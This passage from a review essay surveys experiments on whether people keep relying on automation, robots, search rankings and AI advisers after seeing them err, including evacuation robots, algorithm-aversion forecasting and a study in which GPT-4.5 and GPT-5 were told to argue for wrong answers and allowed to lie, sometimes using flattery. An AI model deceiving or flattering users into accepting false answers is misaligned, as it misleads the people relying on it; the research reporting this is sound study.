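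De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) studied errors in a route-planning task in which people could plan a route themselves or leave it to the computer. Patton (2023), reviewing this literature in the dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports that participants chose the automation more often when it was more reliable. They also used it more when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, as Lee and Moray's operators had. Participants had the free choice that was missing from the Seattle study, but the experiment also changed how often the automation erred, so it supports the performance explanation at least as much as the other explanation.

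*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports a similar pattern with automation that acts instead of giving advice. Participants in a driving simulator rated their trust repeatedly while an automated car drove them. Trust rose during the first part of the drive, dipped after a malfunction and then recovered as the car continued without further errors. Participants who had the system's limits explained to them beforehand showed no dip, which fits the earlier observation that people can accommodate a fault they expect. For the others, the car's renewed good performance is enough to explain the recovery, since the car was no more useful after the malfunction than before it.

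### How accurate an aid has to be

The Federal Highway Administration report advised designers to keep traffic information more than 71% accurate, but 71% was just the higher of the two imperfect levels tested. Drivers might have tolerated 60% accuracy, or might not have tolerated 69%, and the researchers called for tests between 44% and 70%.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, found a similar figure when they pooled 35 comparisons from 20 studies of automated aids that diagnose a situation or warn of a problem. People generally did worse with an aid than without it when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. Unlike the Seattle drivers' ratings of the system, this threshold is based on how well people performed, and someone can keep liking and using an aid that makes her work worse.

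The formula for unchecked use, B − pL, suggests that an average threshold should not be treated as a law, because the break-even point depends on how much an error loses relative to what the aid gains. An aid stops being useful when its error rate p exceeds B/L, the time it saves divided by the loss from an error. A break-even error rate of 30% implies that an error lost about 3.3 times what the aid otherwise gained. If an error loses ten times what the aid gains, the aid has to be at least 90% reliable. Estimates of the reliability at which trust drops sharply also vary. Lee and See found figures of 90%, 70% and 60% in different experiments, and concluded that no single level of reliability leads people to distrust a system.

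Wickens and Dixon also found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when people had a heavy workload. Busy people probably depended on the aid more because they could not do everything themselves. If so, people relied on the aid more when it benefited them more. But the finding comes from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, so it supports this idea without testing it.

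People can judge an aid's accuracy correctly and still miss its mistakes. In an experiment in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants checked truck allocations recommended by a simulated aid, with accuracy ranging from 100% down to 40%. They rightly trusted the less accurate aids less, but they did worse at quality control when the aid was imperfect. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a perfect aid leaves nothing to miss, but their suspicion did not make up for the aid's errors. Participants who reported more experience with route planning and AI algorithms were less accurate.

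### Following a robot that has just lost its way

In the experiments on driving and process control, trust came back after the tool had worked well for a while. Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech did not give their robot time to regain trust in the experiment reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, navigating badly on the way for half of them. Minutes later, the corridor filled with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot's directions, including those who had just seen it navigate badly.

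Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure in more detail. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it performed badly, it went into the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice before finding the right room. The participants, most of them college students, then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article behind a closed door. When they opened the door, they found smoke in the corridor and the robot lit with red lights, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

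The robot gave no accurate guidance between its bad navigation and the alarm, so renewed accuracy can't explain why people followed it. The participants also had another way out. In those respects the experiment is a better test than the ones on traffic reports. Its weakness is that everyone followed the robot, whether it had performed well or badly, and everyone had the same apparent reason to want help, so the result can't show whether people who stood to gain more would have followed more readily.

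The sample of people who saw the robot fail was also small. Even if all 13 people in a sample follow a robot, up to a fifth of people in general might refuse to, at the 95% confidence level.

#### Authority, urgency and doubt about the fire

The robot's perceived usefulness may explain their behaviour. Someone facing a smoky corridor may think a robot built for emergencies knows where the fire is and which exits are open. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". If so, the participants expected the robot's knowledge of the fire and exits to help them greatly, and its trouble finding a meeting room did not seem relevant.

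The researchers suspected that people saw the robot as an authority figure and were more inclined to obey it under the time pressure of an emergency. Authority and urgency can each lead people to follow a robot without judging whether it will help them. A person who is used to following fire wardens may follow anything labelled as one. Someone who feels she has only seconds to decide may follow the first instruction she gets, because comparing exits would take time.

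Participants may instead have doubted that they were in danger. They had come to a university building to take part in research on a robot, and the robot was waiting outside when the smoke appeared. Anyone who guessed that the fire was part of the study could follow the robot at no risk, and might have thought the researchers wanted them to. If so, their behaviour is poor evidence of what people would do in a real fire.

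The team's smaller follow-up studies made the robot's failings more obvious. For several participants, it stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, but some people still followed it in the emergency. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave the way they had come in, and some went towards the room although furniture blocked it. Participants questioned the robot more when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Only 16 of the project's 42 volunteers took part in these variations, so the results show that such behaviour happens but give little idea of how common it is.

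#### The same question in a virtual maze

Three of the same researchers got nearly the opposite result in a related experiment. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited people online to find their way out of virtual mazes laid out like offices. Before each of two mazes, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In the first maze, the robot either went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

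Self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance. Trust was also closely correlated with the decision to use the robot (0.745 between the two yes-or-no answers). However, participants reported their trust after making their choice, so some may have answered in a way that made the choice look sensible.

Time pressure alone can't explain the evacuation result, because the maze participants faced it too. In one version they earned a bonus for leaving quickly, and in another their character died if they were too slow. But a countdown in a browser game is a mild threat compared with smoke and an alarm. The maze also had no robot in the room, no building full of researchers and no sign of official authority. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, but there are too many to tell which one did.

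Like the traffic reports, the maze makes it hard to tell whether people respond to a tool's usefulness or to its performance. A robot that strands its user in a corner is both unreliable and useless, so giving it up makes sense on either explanation. The wandering robot, however, did reach the exit and could still have helped someone who expected to take more than 90 seconds alone. A researcher could have tested usefulness by making the maze harder for some participants while keeping the robot equally slow. Offering money in one version and survival in another compared two kinds of incentive rather than large and small benefits.

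### Making the task harder while the aid stays the same

Changing the difficulty of the task is a more direct way to vary a tool's benefit, since help is worth more to people who are struggling. Patton did this in a series of experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. Participants in a simulated warehouse did two tasks at once, and they did not use the automation more when the workload was heavier. But their self-confidence was also the same under both workloads, so the heavier one may not have seemed hard enough to need help.

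Patton then gave people the task of identifying hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. This time the use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a further experiment with the same task, use varied with how heavy people felt their workload was, and with the difference between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence. Together the results suggest that benefit does influence voluntary use, provided that the user notices it. They may also explain why Lee and Moray's operators kept using manual control as the plant failed. Automation could have helped them a great deal, but they may not have felt they needed it.

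These experiments show who uses an imperfect aid, but they were not designed to make people return to one after an error, so they don't show who does. A difference in how demanding people feel a task is also provides weaker evidence than a difference in the task itself, since people who dislike a task may both rate it as demanding and be glad to hand it over.

In the studies Patton reviews, the correlation between trust and reliance was small on average, which leaves room for other influences, although one experiment by Muir and Moray found a correlation of 0.71. Wiczorek and Meyer found in 2019 that people who trusted an aid less than they trusted themselves still did not do everything by hand. This is a mild case of relying on a tool one distrusts, which Lee and Moray's rule would not predict.

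Patton cites experiments by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which an aid's reliability did not affect how much automation people chose, even when they could choose none. De Vries and colleagues had earlier found that it did. If reliability sometimes makes no difference to people's choices, restored accuracy can't be the only reason they return to an aid. But habit would explain this indifference just as well as the aid's usefulness would.

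A direct test could reuse most of the Seattle experiment's design. Half the drivers would travel in a city they knew and half in one they didn't. All would receive traffic reports that were 77% accurate on every trip, and they would be free to ignore the system. The researchers would count how many used it again after a wrong report, before it had given another right one. Changing the city would be a more useful comparison than raising the bonus, because larger stakes increase both the value of good reports and the harm from bad ones. If drivers in the unfamiliar city returned to the system sooner after the same errors, with no new evidence of its accuracy, the most likely reason would be their greater need for help.

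## Experiments with search results and chatbot advice

A search engine's mistakes usually do little harm. Someone who clicks on a useless link loses a few seconds and can try another. It therefore makes sense to start with the top result even if one doubts that it is the best, so people's preference for top results does not by itself show that they trust the ranking.

For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues reordered Google's results and tracked where college students looked and clicked. The students favoured links near the top of the page even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant to their question. When the researchers made the results worse, the students examined them more closely but still succeeded less often.

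*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers asked 22 Cornell students ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and used a program to alter Google's results pages before the students saw them. One group saw the first two results swapped, another saw all the results in reverse order, and a third saw them in Google's order. None of the students suspected anything.

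Other people then judged which links were more relevant. In the swapped group, the second link was more relevant on 36 pages. Students clicked only the first link on ten of these pages and only the second on seven. On the 28 pages where the first link was more relevant, they clicked only the first link on 15 pages and only the second on one. Relevance therefore affected their choices, but they also favored the top link. Some clicks on links judged less relevant may have been reasonable, since the judges agreed with one another on only 82.5% of the comparisons. When the order was reversed, the average position of the links students clicked moved down from 2.66 to 4.03.

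In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) moved the right result up or down the page. When it was low, people searched for longer and found it less often, and they tried top-ranked results that looked less relevant.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated Pan's experiment with 25 German students in 2016. Position again influenced where the students looked, but relevance influenced their clicks far more than position did. On the reversed pages, the result Google had ranked first was at the bottom but still received about half of the first clicks. Finding it took effort, as students spent 37.6 seconds looking at a reversed page and 16.5 seconds at a normal one. Most of the students were studying library and information science, so they may have been better at searching than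 other people. They also rated the results' relevance themselves after each search, and may have rated some links highly because they had already chosen them.

*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) points out that earlier studies linking rank to clicks had not directly tested whether trust was the reason. Direct answers test acceptance better than links do because an answer makes a claim that the user can believe or reject. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein et al., 2022) describes three experiments with 1,736 Americans on how such answers influence opinions, using an answer box above the search results or a spoken reply. The experiments followed up a 2015 report that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of some demographic groups by up to 80% without people's knowledge. But the behavior of people who don't know that a tool is biased can't show how users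 treat a tool they have caught making errors.

### AI answers in place of links

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary search with AI answers by asking 90 people to choose delivery vehicles. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. One condition provided a search engine that returned links, and the other provided a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

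People with the AI tool averaged 1.6 minutes per task, and those with the search engine averaged 3.4. On the first four tasks the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%. The fifth task included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier vehicle look smaller. Only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

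The AI tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer on that task, and all 27 acted on it. With only 27 cases, the true share of users who catch such an error could still be as high as 10%. The other 24 users got the right figures, often after putting the question in their own words instead of pasting in the instructions. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that nobody asked again even after seeing an abnormally small figure for a large SUV.

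Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, but AI users enjoyed the experience much more, rating it 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.10 in the other group. This fits the idea that people accept a tool's errors because it is fast and pleasant to use, but these users apparently did not know about the error. Participants also received a fixed $4 whether or not they chose correctly, so they had no financial reason to spend extra time checking.

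In other comparisons, relying on a chatbot did no measurable harm. *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, from the market-research institute NIM, describes one in which 1,503 Americans used ChatGPT or Google to choose among three smartphones or theme parks. According to Yazan and colleagues, the ChatGPT users visited fewer other websites and did no worse. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Liang and others in which people performed equally well with Bing Chat and Bing Search but felt more successful with the chatbot.

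#### Highlighting uncertain figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would prompt people to check. They gave 120 participants an AI tool built on GPT-3, an older model that gives a probability for each word or number it produces. One group saw figures in plain text. A second saw figures with a probability of 50% or less in red, and a third also saw the rest in green.

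On the last of three tasks, where the tool tended to make an error, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the group with red highlighting and 58% of the group with red and green. Among people who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, the highlighting groups asked a useful follow-up question 5 times out of 24 when the tool's answer was right and 15 times out of 31 in the task with the error. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 did so in either task.

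The highlighting therefore led people to check more where they needed to, but the experiment made checking unusually effective. The researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task. Anyone who asked again could get the right figures, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even so, more than four in ten people with highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

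Few experiments on search follow users after they have discovered an error. The students in Pan's experiment never learned that their results had been altered, and Spatharioti and colleagues put the error in the last task, so participants had no searches left to do afterward. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues comes closer, because participants who looked up an answer could find out that the chatbot was wrong and then see its answer to the next question. But every page displayed the chatbot's answer automatically, so the experiment can't show who would have gone back to the chatbot by choice.

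### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what people do after learning of repeated errors. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions were hard enough that they got only about half right.

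Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of the four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the main measure was how many people switched to its answer.

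In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the final conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of its group, and the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%. The adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%. Its group later rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right.

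This is one of the clearest cases of people relying on a source they distrust, but trust and reliance were measured at different times. Participants rated the adviser after the fifth conversation, once they had learned whether its last answer was right. They may have trusted it more when they decided to follow it. The group also had fewer than 40 people, so the true share who would follow such an adviser could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%.

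#### How much of the 61% was chance

For the last conversation, the researchers chose a question on which the participant had been very unsure. Average confidence on these questions was 21%, so many participants might have changed their minds without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of such a switch as

(1 − confidence)/2

Someone who is certain would never switch, and someone with no idea would switch half the time. The baseline for these questions averaged 40%, and the always-wrong adviser did about 21 percentage points better than that baseline, a statistically significant difference.

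The choice of question also explains why participants sided with the always-wrong adviser more often in the fifth conversation. Over the first four, they were highly confident in their own answers, and the share of disagreements in which they sided with the adviser fell from 56% to 35%. It rose to 61% in the fifth, when they were less confident in their own answer, although the adviser had done nothing to regain their trust. This resembles the pattern in Lee and Moray's simulated plant, where operators relied on automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

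Participants may also have had reason to doubt that four errors were strong evidence of the adviser's unreliability. Suppose a participant starts with as much confidence as if she had seen ten answers from similar advisers, nine of them right. After four wrong answers, her tally is nine right out of fourteen, or 64%, and she could sensibly follow the adviser on a question she knows nothing about. If she starts with almost no expectation, equivalent to one right answer and one wrong, her tally falls to one right out of six. She should then keep her own answer, because when there are only two options and a source is nearly always wrong, the option it rejects is probably right. The low reliability ratings suggest that many participants were closer to the second case, but the experiment did not measure what they expected at the start.

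#### What happens without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but did not tell them the correct answers. The final adviser's past accuracy then made almost no difference. It persuaded 90% of the students for whom it had always been right, 88% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 89% of those for whom it had always been wrong.

Participants said that the always-right adviser had made incorrect statements less often than the other two. In the early conversations, which were about answers they felt sure of, they also resisted false arguments more than true ones. But this did not make them more wary of the adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

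That caution was partly justified, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In everyday life, people whose confident answers are usually right might recognise an unreliable source because it keeps contradicting them. The design removed this clue. Participants had been wrong on two of the four early questions, and every adviser agreed with them on two, so counting how often an adviser agreed would have revealed nothing about its accuracy. In an earlier study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, which Jones and colleagues cite, people guessing the dates of historical events could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, perhaps because a wildly wrong date is easy to recognise.

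The results also suggest that trust in AI advice starts high. The adviser was about as persuasive when participants had no feedback on it as when they had seen it proved right four times. Feedback mainly reduced reliance on bad advisers and did little to increase reliance on good ones.

### Arguments and bare hints

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, which ruled out the possibility that the first two had recruited different kinds of people. It also made the last question much harder for the adviser. This time it was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was 2.8%.

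Half of the participants had conversations as before. The others saw a single message from "The LLM Assistant" that named an answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's final answer in each of the four experiments. The baselines for the second and fourth are calculated from participants' average confidence.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before | Chance baseline |
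|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2 | AI conversation | no | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 39% |
| 3 | AI conversation | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% | 3% |
| 3 | AI conversation | no | 38% | not tested | 48% | 3% |
| 3 | AI hint | yes | 25% | not tested | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | AI hint | no | 19% | not tested | 16% | 3% |
| 4 | AI conversation | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested | about 5% |
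| 4 | human conversation | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested | about 5% |

With feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21% of participants to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. That was not significantly above chance, so feedback combined with strong self-confidence protected people considerably. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

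In the first experiment, where people needed advice more, 61% followed the discredited adviser, compared with 21% in the third. Most of that gap comes from the different baselines. People followed the adviser 21 percentage points more often than expected by chance in the first experiment and 18 points more often in the third. Among people who would otherwise have kept their answer, the adviser persuaded about 35% in the first experiment and 19% in the third. Uncertainty probably does make people more willing to follow bad advice, but by less than the threefold difference in the raw percentages.

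The chatbot and the hint had identical records of accuracy, but the chatbot was more persuasive. After four wrong answers and no feedback, a conversation persuaded 48% and a hint 16%. With feedback about accuracy, the figures were 21% and 6%. The difference between conversations and hints must therefore come from what the conversation added, which was mostly argument. Feedback made both less persuasive, which suggests that people were learning how reliable the adviser was rather than forming a special bond with it.

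### Human advisers and suspected deception

The fourth experiment used adults recruited online. The advisers were now either GPT-5 or other participants, all given the same instructions to persuade. Everyone received feedback, and advisers had been right either always or half the time. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. There was already a gap in first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed (83% for the AI, 50% for humans), before either kind of adviser had a record.

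A good record also helped only the AI. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. However, the human advisers were not experts, and they often had to defend answers they did not understand. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human adviser told a participant that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. The AI's messages were also typically four times as long. The experiment therefore shows that people reasonably prefer a fluent and knowledgeable AI to an amateur, but not how the AI would compare with an expert such as a physics teacher.

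As a group, participants could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or deceptive. In the first experiment, every false claim came from an instruction to argue for the wrong answer. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser had made honest mistakes and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9 for the always-wrong adviser, and both were 4.9 for the one that was right half the time. These averages could hide a split between people who were sure of one explanation and people who were sure of the other.

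How much an adviser's past errors should count depends on whether they were honest mistakes or attempts to mislead. An adviser that makes honest mistakes about probability may still be good at physics, so a user can reasonably judge each answer by its reasoning. But a convincing argument shouldn't reassure the user if the adviser is trying to mislead them.

### Persuasion as a rival explanation

When participants received feedback, these experiments met most of the conditions for showing that usefulness outweighs known errors. Participants learned that the adviser was wrong, saw no sign that it was improving, and could use their own answer instead. But none of the experiments varied how much the adviser's help was worth, so they can't show that people followed it because they expected to benefit.

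The adviser offered participants little practical benefit. They had already answered the questions, so it saved them no work, and Jones and colleagues did not pay them for correct answers. Participants also had to go through each conversation, even if they would otherwise have closed the chat window after the second error, so the experiments measured acceptance of the adviser's answers and not continued use.

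The adviser's persuasiveness is therefore at least as good an explanation. A person can decide that a source is unreliable and still find its next argument convincing. The difference between conversations and hints fits this explanation, and so does an analysis of what the AI wrote. When the AI's first message flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this is a correlation. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who said they knew more about the subject were not.

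Most commercial chatbots are not instructed to defend a wrong answer no matter what, and they may correct it when a user objects. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded even though it was instructed to defend its answer. Across the experiments, AI advisers won only 8% of disagreements when they conceded, compared with 71% when they did not. The results therefore show how persuasive a chatbot can be when it is instructed to defend its answer, and they probably overstate how often ordinary errors persist after a user objects.

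Persuasion and perceived benefit may also be hard to separate, because a convincing explanation can feel like help. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence on the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

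## Experiments in which people turn away after errors

In the experiments with an AI adviser, many people followed the adviser right after seeing it fail. In forecasting studies, however, people who watch an algorithm make predictions often become less willing to use it, even when it predicts better than they do and they lose money by refusing it. These findings are the best evidence against the idea that usefulness outweighs known errors.

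### Betting on the worse forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own errors beside the model's. Another saw only the model's results, a third saw only their own, and a fourth skipped the practice.

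Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38. Even so, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not make people similarly reluctant to use their own forecasts.

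The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. It appeared too when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Those 610 were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline experiment, but it was in a repeat with 1,036 people.

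These experiments meet most of the conditions for a good test of what people do after an error. Participants saw the errors and had an alternative to the model, the model stayed the same, and the researchers observed a choice with money at stake.

Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, but many still did. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model would make perfect predictions more often than they would. Among them, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

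Some of the lost confidence was also justified. People who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was still far too high. However, people also overrated themselves, and those who had seen both forecasters still expected the model to get nearly twice as many states right as they would. A more realistic view of the model therefore can't explain why they bet against it. When people were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster, most chose the human.

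### A small power to adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did.

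A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed to choose the model. When they could not change its forecasts, 47% chose it. The share was 71% when they could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. People typically used about half of the adjustment they were allowed. A change of one or two percentiles hardly matters when the average error is 17.5, so they seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the ability to correct it.

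In both experiments, people learned of the model's errors from a sentence in the instructions. A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether people would keep using the model after experiencing its errors. They made ten forecasts using the model, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose the model, either alone or combined with their own judgement. But everyone could adjust the model's forecasts in the second round, so the experiment can't show how many would have stopped using it if they hadn't had that option.

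Being able to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to rely on another person. In a further study with 2,014 participants, the option to change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Participants were told that both sources had the same average error. With or without the option to adjust, more of them chose the algorithm than the person, which does not fit well with a general dislike of machines.

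#### Replications and meta-analyses

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the finding that letting people change an algorithm's output significantly reduces their aversion to it. Letting them influence the algorithm's design had a much smaller effect. This supports the view that people want a say over the particular answer they are about to use.

Other remedies have had smaller effects on average. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, at 0.55 standard deviations. The researchers thought it promising to tell people how many others had found an algorithm useful, or to present the task as more objective.

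*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that tries to explain why some studies find that people prefer humans and others that they prefer AI. According to National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Perceived capability is close to perceived benefit, so this fits the usefulness explanation. But a general preference for humans or AI is only indirect evidence of what people do after a particular tool fails them.

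### Trust that stays low

People may not return to a tool just because it works well again, since their trust can fall even as the tool improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked participants to identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated aid. In one group, trust fell as the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust increased as reliability rose from 70% to 100%.

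The equation in Lee and See would predict that the first group's trust would fall and then recover. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, reports that trust kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. The lab attributes this to people learning early to ignore the aid's recommendations and no longer noticing whether the advice was right. Nobody told them how well the aid was doing.

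This makes the result less paradoxical, since people can't respond to an improvement they haven't seen. It also resembles Lee and See's account of operators who take manual control and can no longer watch the automation. However, the lab did not run the same experiment with feedback, so its explanation is a plausible guess. The drop in trust also doesn't show that people stopped following the aid.

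*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) reports an experiment on the effect of a single early error. In it, 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, of which only the third answer was wrong. After each answer, they rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall. Trust dropped immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. Some participants expressed lasting distrust despite the later correct answers.

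The slow recovery of trust need not be a bias, because a careful observer with little prior knowledge of the model would also have regained trust gradually. A reliability rating concerns one answer, so it can return to normal as soon as the next answer is right, but trust in the model should reflect its whole record. The model's error rate was a third after three questions, 10% after ten and 5% after twenty. The participants only viewed and rated answers, so the study can't show whether any of them would have stopped using the model.

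### The timing and severity of errors

Two studies seem to disagree about whether early or late errors are worse. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. The experiment measured both trust and reliance, meaning how far people moved their judgements towards the advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

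After a late error, people said they trusted the algorithm less but did not measurably rely on it less. Judged by their ratings alone, they would have seemed to turn away from it. A good record may have made them more tolerant of an error, as Kahr and colleagues suggest. But recovery came after further good advice, so the performance explanation accounts for it without reference to usefulness.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that errors damaged trust more when they came late. They asked 364 people to imagine either moderating social media for children or looking for military threats. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, it wrongly flagged one harmless image, and the error came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.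 Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked about trust at different times. Freel and colleagues asked only at the end, so people who saw a late error had no chance to see the AI do well again. One participant whose AI failed on the first image described going from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

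The severity of the error mattered here, whereas in the Seattle driving experiment it made no significant difference whether a wrong traffic report sent drivers into a jam. This may be because a false military alarm is more memorable than losing a few cents. Freel and colleagues also conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting, because all the significant differences between pairs of groups occurred there. That conclusion is shaky because the setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. Compared with no error, a severe late error lowered trust by 0.55 points in the social media setting and 0.85 in the military one, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

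The experiment measured how much participants said they trusted the AI, but not their behaviour. Many wanted a human to review the AI's decisions, which would mean using it but checking it more.

#### When people can weigh the advice

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had participants manage flood defences over ten rounds. Participants forecast a river's level, saw advice and then revised their forecast. They all received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from an expert. The first piece of advice was so bad that following it lost them 30% of their starting tokens, and the rest was good.

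The researchers measured reliance by the weight that people gave to advice:

weight = |final forecast − initial forecast| / |advice − initial forecast|

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. After the first error, the weight on the algorithm's advice did not fall significantly more than the weight on the expert's. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's. With 87 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate aversion to the algorithm at the start, and the evidence for the later difference is weak. Still, these participants could adopt some of the advice in each round, whereas those in the 2015 experiments had to choose one forecaster for all the rounds that counted.

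### How much people will pay for an unreliable tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much less people value a tool after seeing it fail, which a yes-or-no choice can't show. They had 577 American adults bid for an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Before bidding, participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams for someone else. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

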